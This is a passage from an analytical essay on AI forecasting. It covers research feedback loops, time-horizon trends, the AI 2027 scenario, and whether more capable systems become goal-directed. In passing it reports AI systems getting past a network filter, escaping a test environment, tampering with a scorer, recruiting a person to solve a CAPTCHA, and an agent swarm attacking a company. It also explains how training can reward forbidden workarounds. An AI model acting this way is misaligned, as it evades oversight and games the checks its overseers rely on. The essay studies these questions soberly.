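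In the simplest version of such a model, if the product g is below 1, progress runs at 1/(1 − g) times the pace it would have without the loop. The doubled pace in METR's finding would require a g of only 0.5, even if AI caused all of the speedup, so the finding doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. But the pace rises quickly as g gets closer to 1, reaching four times the pace without the loop at g = 0.75 and ten times at g = 0.9.

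In September, before METR's report, Cunningham, Wu and colleagues published what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger. They also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI might improve much more on AI research benchmarks than at other valuable work, in which case a loop would mostly make AI better at building AI.

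People who expect the loop to take off tend to think that AI research resembles mathematics. The Noahpinion essay quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years wherever answers can be checked and tasks can be practised thousands of times. He thinks AI research has the same properties. He adds that automated researchers would work around the clock and about ten times as fast as people, so each would produce roughly 50 times as much per week as a human.

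In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents wrote good code but ran out of ideas, which is some evidence against the analogy. AI research also needs experiments, and a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. A company could keep such researchers busy only if it had far more compute for experiments or if they learned much more from each experiment.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions whether adding more agents would help. He finds that more agents finish a collection of problems sooner but add little on the harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. For example, if a hundred agents attempt a problem independently, their combined chance of solving it is 63% when each has a 1% chance, but only one in ten thousand when each has a one-in-a-million chance. Copies of the same model also tend to get stuck in the same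 places, so their attempts aren't fully independent. Naam admits that his conclusion rests on few experiments.

Naam (2026) had also argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating yet. METR's report weakened that argument for one company, but not his main argument that returns diminish at every step of the loop and would keep diminishing even if AI did all the research.

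### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad states these doubts in general form in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), where he argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim requires rapid growth to last through a great many rounds of improvement. Thorstad thinks this is a very strong assumption, and that the claim's defenders have not supported it nearly well enough.

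He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part allows, so if coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous at most doubles the researcher's speed. Computers and energy are finite. And in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement.

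Much of the recent evidence fits this. Garicano and Imas found the rising cost per unit of progress that Thorstad would predict. Anthropic's employees claim a 12-fold gain in productivity, while the company's models improve only twice as fast. Exaggeration probably explains some of that gap, but bottlenecks would produce one too. Even the ECI's straight line looks like Thorstad's pattern from chess, in which inputs grow exponentially while the score rises by the same amount each year.

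But diminishing returns don't stop progress as long as the inputs keep growing. Computer chips are the standard example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the density of a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because the number of researchers grew by about 7% a year. AI could make such growth easier to sustain, since a company can add AI systems that do research much faster than a country can train people.

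METR's investigation found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence against Thorstad, but it is rather fragile because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, METR says it isn't confident in its assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

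Thorstad's argument is therefore a strong objection to assuming, from one year of doubled speed, that the speed will double again and again, but a weak objection to the forecast that AI will keep improving rapidly through 2027, because none of the constraints he lists has visibly taken hold yet. It makes a slowdown more likely in the decades after that, but neither his argument nor the fitted curves show when one would start.

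### Companies can also stop

All the causes discussed so far depend on people deciding to train another model, and in 2026 some developers paused or delayed training. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

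OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India, it stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter, and said it would pause all other training that involved tools for its most capable models. In *AI #188*, thezvi adds that the company had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended.

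These pauses show that whether progress continues depends partly on developers' choices. Developers stopped even though they had the money, the chips and strong commercial reasons to continue. No one could have predicted this from an exponential fitted to the scores in July, and such a curve can't be used to predict future laws or accidents either.

The pauses were short, though, and barely affected the trend. A two-week pause delays every later point on the curve by about two weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, about two months after it pulled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic completed training runs throughout the summer and autumn, and METR measured a doubled pace while Amodei was publicly asking the industry to slow down.

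A lasting slowdown would have to be collective, and companies would need some way to check on each other. thezvi reports that OpenAI has offered one by publishing how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, urging others to do the same and proposing the figure as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have also supported Amodei's call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected it.

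The Noahpinion essay argues that none of this is likely to matter in the long run. Halving the pace, it says, might move a turning point from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but preventing it would require everyone to stop completely. The essay cites the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that anyone who forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. It is plausible that a permanent worldwide ban would fail for this reason. But a political decision could easily make forecasts of powerful AI "within a few years" wrong by two or five years.

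### "In the limit"

People often defend the version of the trend argument that gives no date by saying that AI will surpass us "in the limit", whatever happens along the way. This conflates two claims.

- The horizon always increases: for any two dates, it is longer at the later one.
- The horizon passes every level: for any level H you care to name, there is a date by which it exceeds H.

The logistic curve at the start of this section satisfies the first claim but not the second, because it rises forever without reaching 1,000 hours. Yearly improvement is evidence only for the first claim, so the trend argument needs premise 4, that no ceiling lies below very high levels.

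Even growth without a ceiling may be too slow to matter. Imagine an index that gains one point in the first year, half a point in the second, a third of a point in the third, and so on. Unlike gains that halve every year, these add up to a total with no upper limit. But the index takes 83 years to reach 5 points and more than 12,000 years to reach 10. A prediction that it will eventually pass 10 is correct, but that is too far off to plan around.

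Physics presumably limits intelligence, since any computer has finite energy and matter. For the trend argument, it only matters whether that limit is well above the human level.

There are good reasons to think that intelligence can exceed the human level, and most of them don't depend on the trend. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles in the same time. Machines can also be larger than a skull, and people can copy them. Human brains evolved under constraints that machines don't share, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible thinker met those constraints too.

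This argument shows that much better minds are physically possible, but not that present methods can produce them. A model that only imitates human writing, for example, might level off near the best human writers. Reinforcement learning removes that obstacle where results can be checked, because it rewards whatever works, including solutions no human has thought of. Chess programs passed the best human players decades ago, and their progress didn't slow at the human level. The recent proofs suggest that the same is happening in mathematics.

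AI has not yet made comparable progress where checking takes years. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* asks whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or a great many separate skills. If it is a few abilities, training on mathematics and code should make a model better than people in nearly every area. If it is many skills, developers have to work through them one at a time, and AI could remain near or below human level for a long time at those with slow feedback. The essay leans towards many skills, and notes that AI has not gained much traction in most jobs other than coding.

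Some tasks also have a ceiling on how well they can be done. No amount of intelligence beats perfect play at noughts and crosses, and chaos in the atmosphere limits a weather forecast for next year more than the forecaster's skill does. A system could be far more intelligent than people and still be only slightly better at such tasks.

AI systems could also pass the human level through speed and numbers. Suppose models matched a good researcher in every field but never had better ideas. A company that ran a million of them, each ten times as fast as a person, would still get more done than any human institution. Naam's results suggest that it would disappoint on the hardest problems, but most of what people do is easier than that. So the limit on what AI systems can do together is probably well above the human level, even if the limit for a single model is close to it.

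### What a conclusion without a date is worth

Together, these reasons make it likely that very intelligent systems are possible and that people will build them if they keep trying for long enough. This undermines any plan that assumes machines will always need people for the difficult parts. It also justifies some research now into how to control such systems, since that research may take decades.

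The claim that very intelligent, agent-like systems will arrive eventually is not enough to show that the matter is urgent. It gives a government no reason to act this year rather than in 2060, and no later observation could prove it wrong, because the systems might always arrive afterwards. Showing urgency requires an estimate of how long the drivers of progress will last. On present evidence, they seem likely to last another year or so. After that, a forecast depends mainly on how strong the feedback loop becomes and how long investors keep paying, and the published data on both are poor.

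## How well have earlier extrapolations done?

People forecast AI in roughly three ways. Some extend a curve through past measurements, and some ask experts or experienced forecasters for their judgment. Others write a scenario, which is a story with dates in which each development causes the next. Forecasters often combine these methods, but each method goes wrong in a different way.

Few earlier forecasts can be checked against known outcomes, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. Most of those that can be checked covered only the next year or two.

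### Expert judgment

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it rose to 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 67%. Progress fell short of the forecasts on only one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can handle images altered to fool them.

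More recent forecasters have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026, from recent benchmark results, that the median expert in its surveys was substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

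Experts' longer-range forecasts can't be scored yet, but they are unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart. The release of one or two new models can apparently change forecasts about the 2050s.

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 survey respondents with the results at the end of the year. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

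| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

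(A new OpenAI model, o3, raised some of the starting values while the survey was under way: SWE-bench Verified to about 72% and FrontierMath to 24%.)

Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from their stated reasons that many didn't extend the existing trend and only noted that the benchmark looked hard. This is some evidence that extending trends works better than intuition. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were responsible, because it put the error rate at 5 to 10%, but OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in about a sixth of the problems. The forecasters' error may therefore have come more from misjudging the test than from misjudging the models.

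### Curves that were too slow

When METR published its first chart in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour, so that trend implied roughly six hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Press accounts of METR's November update put Astra and other recent models at about a working week. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but that is unlikely to explain a more than sixfold difference. In a March 2025 article, Todd worked out what a "continuation of trend" would mean for the end of 2026, and he also underestimated the pace of progress.

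Forecasters who expected a sudden acceleration didn't do well either. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning might bring 50% horizons of eight hours by the summer of 2025. This didn't happen, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without a very large jump. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

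He next forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days over the following two years, which was too slow. Starting from METR's later figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5, that rate gives about 18 hours for September 2026. The 135-day rate he had just measured would have given 27 hours, which is closer to a working week but still short of it. The eight-hour horizon came only about half a year late, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

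Greenblatt had good reasons for caution: he suspected that a single model, o3, had produced a one-time jump, and he saw signs of diminishing returns. But he was also writing when people were pessimistic about AI progress. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that GPT-5 was right on the existing capabilities trend, though the public saw it as a flop. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and said they would take another decade to get working. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Over those few months, extrapolating the trend would have produced better forecasts than following the prevailing pessimism.

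### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research until companies fully automate coding early in 2027, and the rapid progress that follows leads to superintelligence within the year. The scenario contains many concrete predictions that can be checked against what happened.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that events kept up with the AI 2027 scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, though in July 2026 the group added a note putting the figure closer to 75%. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but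 unreliable in practice.

Results for individual predictions varied widely around the 65%. The story predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons have two results because the group had published a chart containing an error. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on the chart.

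The choice of average also matters. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop them from dominating. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75%, or a median of 84%. These are defensible choices, but the authors are grading their own work, and someone less sympathetic might have marked the qualitative predictions more harshly. (Naam's comparison of such forecasts with company data is much less flattering.)

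The takeoff in the story begins 21 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32 and the takeoff begins in late 2027. At 75%, they become 28 and it begins in August 2027. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after adjusting for that it estimated mid-2028. This is still extrapolation, but of a causal story instead of a single curve, and it assumes that a single figure for the pace in 2025 applies to the entire timetable.

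Another story-based forecast has a similar record. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, rates three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. *AI 2027* also misjudged the industry. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the group behind it now estimates zero to two. Both stories seem to have predicted the technology better than they predicted the competition between companies.

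### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). FutureSearch (2026), whose own forecast was more conservative, observes that the group's forecasters moved gradually towards its position during 2025 and then quickly moved back.

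The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

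Their main reason is METR's investigation at Anthropic. They calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Progress had been running at 65 to 75% of the pace that scenario predicted, but the scenario now looks too slow on the variable that matters most to its story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

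The new forecast relies on METR's estimate and so shares its weaknesses. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, when METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, it found that scores had risen from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, and the 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

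Lifland and colleagues support the date with several simple extrapolations, which mostly fall between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also took their old model, kept only the simulated futures that contained a 1.7-fold speed-up, and got a median of February 2027. But if the actual outcome falls in the outer 4% of a model's predictions, the model may be wrong in ways that also make the remaining simulations unreliable. The group looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

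New evidence justified revising the forecast, but three large revisions in under a year mean that any single date from this model, including the latest, deserves little confidence.

### Revenue larger than the world economy

Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026. Over the preceding five and a half months it had doubled every 1.9 months on average, a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Wiblin points out that naively extending this growth would make Anthropic's revenue equal to current world output in early 2028. He uses the extrapolation to show how extreme the growth is, and adds that it is based on averages over very short periods.

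The arithmetic is correct. World output is well over $100 trillion, about eleven doublings away, which would take less than two years. Nobody believes the result, because a company can't sell more than everyone produces. By the end of July the curve had already reached about $100 billion, but Reuters, citing a source, reported a little over $65 billion.

A gentler curve can do well at first and still fail later. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Extending that growth gives $146 billion for the end of 2026, which looks too low, since Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to pass $200 billion by then. But the same curve gives $3.4 trillion for the end of 2028, several times what the most successful companies in history have earned in a year, and it overtakes world output in 2031. Relying on the curve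 for three years would therefore require a very good explanation of where the money would come from.

We know revenue has a limit, even though the data don't show it. Time horizons have no such obvious limit, so it is harder to notice when an extrapolation has stopped making sense. If a time horizon of one working week doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 200 years of full-time work by late 2030. No person has ever done a task that long, so there is nothing to compare the model with. Greenblatt expects horizons to stop having a clear meaning much earlier, when they reach about one month at 80% reliability.

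### The trends people remember

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is famous because it lasted for decades while people kept announcing its end. Defenders of extrapolation like to cite it, but hardly anyone cites the clock speed of the same chips, which rose several hundredfold in personal computers between the early 1980s and 2004 and has not even doubled since.

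The effect can be large. Suppose 100 quantities are growing exponentially, and half of the surviving trends break every five years. After twenty years, about six are left. Someone who studies only those six will find that every trend has held for twenty years, but each still has only an even chance of lasting another five.

Forecasts registered in advance avoid this problem because someone chose the quantity before knowing the outcome. METR's chart partly qualifies. METR chose the measure after seeing the data up to early 2025, but the points since then are new, and they rose faster than the old line. The claim that growth would continue has held up so far, though the new data cover less than two years. People may also pay so much attention to this chart partly because it kept rising, and less to benchmarks on which models stalled.

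### From next year's scores to very intelligent agents

Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. They disagreed about what the scores would lead to, and a year of accurate forecasts doesn't show which group is right about that.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used time horizons to predict when coding would be fully automated. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon a system would need before a company preferred to do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Even a forecast that gets the horizon right at every date may therefore not show when full automation will happen. They now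 prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but depends heavily on employees' self-reports.

Forecasts about agency have almost no track record. The closest question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from model autonomy from low to medium. The median forecaster gave this a 65% chance, and it happened. One correct forecast at 65% is little evidence of accuracy, and the rating was about what models were able to do. None of the forecasts with known outcomes tested whether more capable models also become more inclined to pursue goals of their own.

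## Do more capable systems become more agent-like?

Suppose a company tells an AI system to make its website load faster. The system might work on the problem for three hours without help. It might decide by itself that it needs to see the server's logs, and try to get access to them. It might even keep favouring the website the next day, when another user has asked it to plan the company's budget. These are three different kinds of agency, and premise 5 of the trend argument, that agency rises with intelligence and ingenuity, is much easier to support for some of them than for others.

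| Kind of agency | In the example | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long tasks on instruction | Working on the website for three hours | Success on long tasks |
| Choosing intermediate goals unprompted | Seeking access to the logs | Important steps that nobody suggested |
| Holding stable goals across situations | Favouring the website while planning the budget | A pull towards the same outcome under many unrelated instructions |

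Time horizons measure only the ability to carry out long tasks. A model that drops each goal when the task ends could have the same time horizon as a model that has a lasting goal of its own and does its tasks well to avoid being retrained.

Time horizons give only partial evidence about intermediate goals. A model can hardly finish a day's work without setting some, but its time horizon doesn't show whether those goals were obvious or the model's own idea. When a model chooses a goal that nobody wanted, such as tampering with the scorer, the measurement becomes ambiguous, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A trend toward longer time horizons therefore doesn't establish a trend toward unprompted goals, much less stable ones. Expecting those to increase too requires a reason to think that they come with capability.

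### Tools and agents

The debate often starts from Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. A tool calculates which action would best serve some aim and shows the answer to a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool, because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

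In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect more capable systems to become more agent-like. The first is economic. A person who has to approve every action slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the AI improves. If an AI takes 90 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it, removing the person saves 10% of the time. If a better AI needs only 9 minutes, removing the person saves more than half. The second reason is that people may start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the human partners once contributed a great deal. By about 2007, Branwen reports, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

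His other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose its next experiment learns more from the same number of experiments than one that has to accept whatever data it gets. A medical trial that may stop early, for example, often needs only a fraction of the patients. Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. If T is the set of things a tool can do and A is the larger set open to an agent, then

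max over A of value ≥ max over T of value

because the agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This assumes that the agent has learnt when acting doesn't help, as Branwen acknowledges. The inequality also leaves open how large the advantage is, and whether it is worth the accidents that an acting system might cause.

The economic argument has held up well. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reports that AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent" and were putting vast resources into autonomous systems. OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily in their daily work. Companies have found plenty of demand for systems that act, although in 2022 Grace had described a possible future in which most customers would want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal.

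However, customers want systems that act for them. They pay for an assistant that carries out long tasks, and they accept that it will choose some of the steps. They don't pay extra for one that has its own plans and pursues them in every job. Commercial demand is therefore a good reason to expect the kind of agency that time horizons measure, a fair reason to expect systems to set intermediate goals unprompted, and a poor reason to expect them to have stable goals of their own.

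The argument about intelligence is harder to assess, because Branwen counts many things as action. One of his examples is a neural network selecting which parts of an image to process most. That may well make the network more accurate, but it has little to do with pursuing a goal in the world. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after such training. This suggests that a developer can get much of the intelligence first and add the ability to act later.

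### Planning and strategic awareness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more exact account of the agents that people worry about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he describes systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, engineering, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
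- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

A program that schedules deliveries may plan well without strategic awareness, because its model doesn't include the fact that its operators could switch it off. A chatbot may know a lot about power without planning anything.

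Of these properties, strategic awareness depends most directly on capability. A system can't give excellent advice on military or business strategy without accurately understanding the effects of having power, so developers would find it very hard to keep that knowledge out of a very capable general model. They have more choice about planning, because they decide whether to train a model to carry out plans, which tools to connect it to, and how long to let it run.

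Carlsmith treats the feasibility of very intelligent, agent-like systems and the incentives to build them as separate premises. He put the chance of strong incentives at 80%, assuming the systems become feasible. The capability trend bears mainly on feasibility. It also strengthens the incentives, since better agents are worth more, but a company has to weigh that value against the risks.

Carlsmith's definition doesn't require stable goals. A system whose only objective is the one in its latest instruction can have all three properties. He also warns that vagueness about such concepts is one of the most likely ways for an argument like his to mislead.

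### Does training on long tasks make a system want things?

Nate Soares links capability and goals more directly in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He notes that nobody can fully plan a long project in advance. A biologist can't write down what to do after every possible result of every experiment, because the list would be far too long. She has to keep her goal in mind and change her plan whenever something goes wrong. Soares says that a system which keeps steering towards an outcome despite all sorts of obstacles wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense", whatever is going on inside it. He regards the ability to do long tasks and this kind of wanting as more or less the same thing.

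Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects in the discussion of Soares's post that the user may still control what such a system wants, because it finds ways around the obstacles to whatever the user asks for. Arguments about AI risk concern systems whose aims people can't control, so he thinks the case for danger uses "want" in two different senses. Another participant points out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop an opponent from turning over the board.

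Soares's defenders reply that he claimed only that a system must want something, not that it must want the particular thing its developers trained it for. A system that can answer very hard and varied questions, they say, is unlikely to have "answer questions" as its main goal. They also point out that a language model might want nothing by itself and still be part of a larger system that wants something. If a program keeps prompting the model for the next step towards a fixed aim and then carries out each answer, the combination pursues that aim.

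The second reply is right, but it makes agency depend on what people build around the model. The first relies on a claim Christiano disputes, that skill at pursuing many goals requires an underlying goal of one's own. Evidence since then gives him some support. The same model can now spend hours on one user's software and then hours on another user's accounts, with no obvious sign that it is pursuing anything across both. One participant predicted roughly this, saying that AI would manage long tasks "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". But everyday use is a weak test, since a system with a hidden goal might behave in the same way.

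Training gives a reason to expect persistence. Suppose that, in the reinforcement learning described earlier, a model makes eight attempts at a task with a broken component. Seven attempts end with an honest report that the task can't be done, and earn 0. One attempt finds a way around the fault and earns 1. The average score is 0.125, so the adjustment is +0.875 for the workaround and −0.125 for each honest report. Unless the scorer checks whether the workaround was allowed, a forbidden one gets the same adjustment as a permitted one. Over many such tasks, the model learns to keep going when it should have stopped.

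In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky say that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. They mention OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. Both are good examples of unprompted intermediate goals, but in both the model was trying to finish the task its testers had set.

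Limited quantitative evidence also links persistence with skill. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tests the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks done without help. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated with scores on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, at r = 0.95, and three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and general progress probably inflates the correlations. They also concern how well a model pursues a goal it is given, not whether it has goals of its own.

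### Coherence arguments

Coherence arguments are supposed to show that advanced systems will end up with stable goals. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. Starting with a pear, it pays a cent for a banana, another for an apple, and a third to get the pear back. After a hundred rounds, it has lost three dollars and has the same pear it started with.

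The system can avoid such losses if its preferences form a consistent ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger result about choices between gambles. If an agent can compare any two gambles, never prefers in circles, and meets two further conditions of consistency, then it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and u(o) is a number for how much the agent values the outcome. If an agent's utilities are 10 for an apple, 6 for a banana and 0 for a pear, it would rather have a banana for certain than toss a coin for an apple or a pear, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 5.

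The rest of the argument is that an inconsistent system wastes resources by its own standards, and a capable system will notice and correct this. As it removes more inconsistencies, it would approach an agent that maximises a single utility function in every situation.

One problem is that having a utility function is a very weak condition. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post observes that every sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually did and 0 to everything else. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise notes that trivial agents can easily meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. To infer from an agent's coherence that it cares about the future of the world, one has to assume from the start that its preferences are about that future.

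Grace doubts that a system which tries to become more coherent will always succeed. Her example is a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. But its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas. She suspects that failed repairs like this are less common than successful ones. Her more important point is that the pressure towards coherence has finite strength, and nobody knows how quickly it would change a given system.

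It is also unclear why the pressure should produce a single goal for all situations. An assistant might bargain for a buyer in one conversation and for a seller in the next. Its preferences are inconsistent if we treat both conversations as the work of one agent, but this harms neither client. The developer has no reason to fix it, since an assistant that can represent either side is more useful than one that always favours buyers.

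The coherence argument is stronger for systems that rewrite themselves. A system that kept modifying itself would stop only when it found nothing left to correct, and by then it might be quite coherent. METR's investigation at Anthropic didn't find AI that designs its successors without human help. Coherence arguments may therefore apply to some future systems, but they do little to explain today's agents, and rising scores don't support these arguments.

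### What does "goal-directed" mean?

Grace argues that the case for expecting goal-directed AI uses "goal-directed" in several senses. Customer demand, training and coherence arguments might each favour a different property. The danger comes mainly from utility maximisers, because almost anything in the universe could help a maximiser a little, so it has a reason to seek control over everything. Companies may want systems that pursue goals without wanting utility maximisers.

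She describes a range of cases that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A far more goal-directed one would buy insulation, fund research and eventually build a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Between these extremes she places "weak pseudo-agents", which reliably make some outcome more likely without looking for strange new ways to achieve it. A household robot might consist of very many reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house well, and nothing in its design would lead it to reorganise its own preferences.

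Grace thinks companies may prefer less goal-directed systems. If extreme goal-directedness has terrible side effects, milder versions probably have milder ones, which customers would notice and dislike. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on an intermediate level of agency, though probably higher than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the customer.

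Branwen would reply that competition puts those who restrict their AI systems at a disadvantage. A trading firm whose system waits for human approval loses to one whose system doesn't, and armies face the same pressure. This is a good argument about how much people will let AI do without approval, but it is less convincing about utility maximisation, since a firm can let its system trade in microseconds without wanting it to pursue any goal beyond today's trades.

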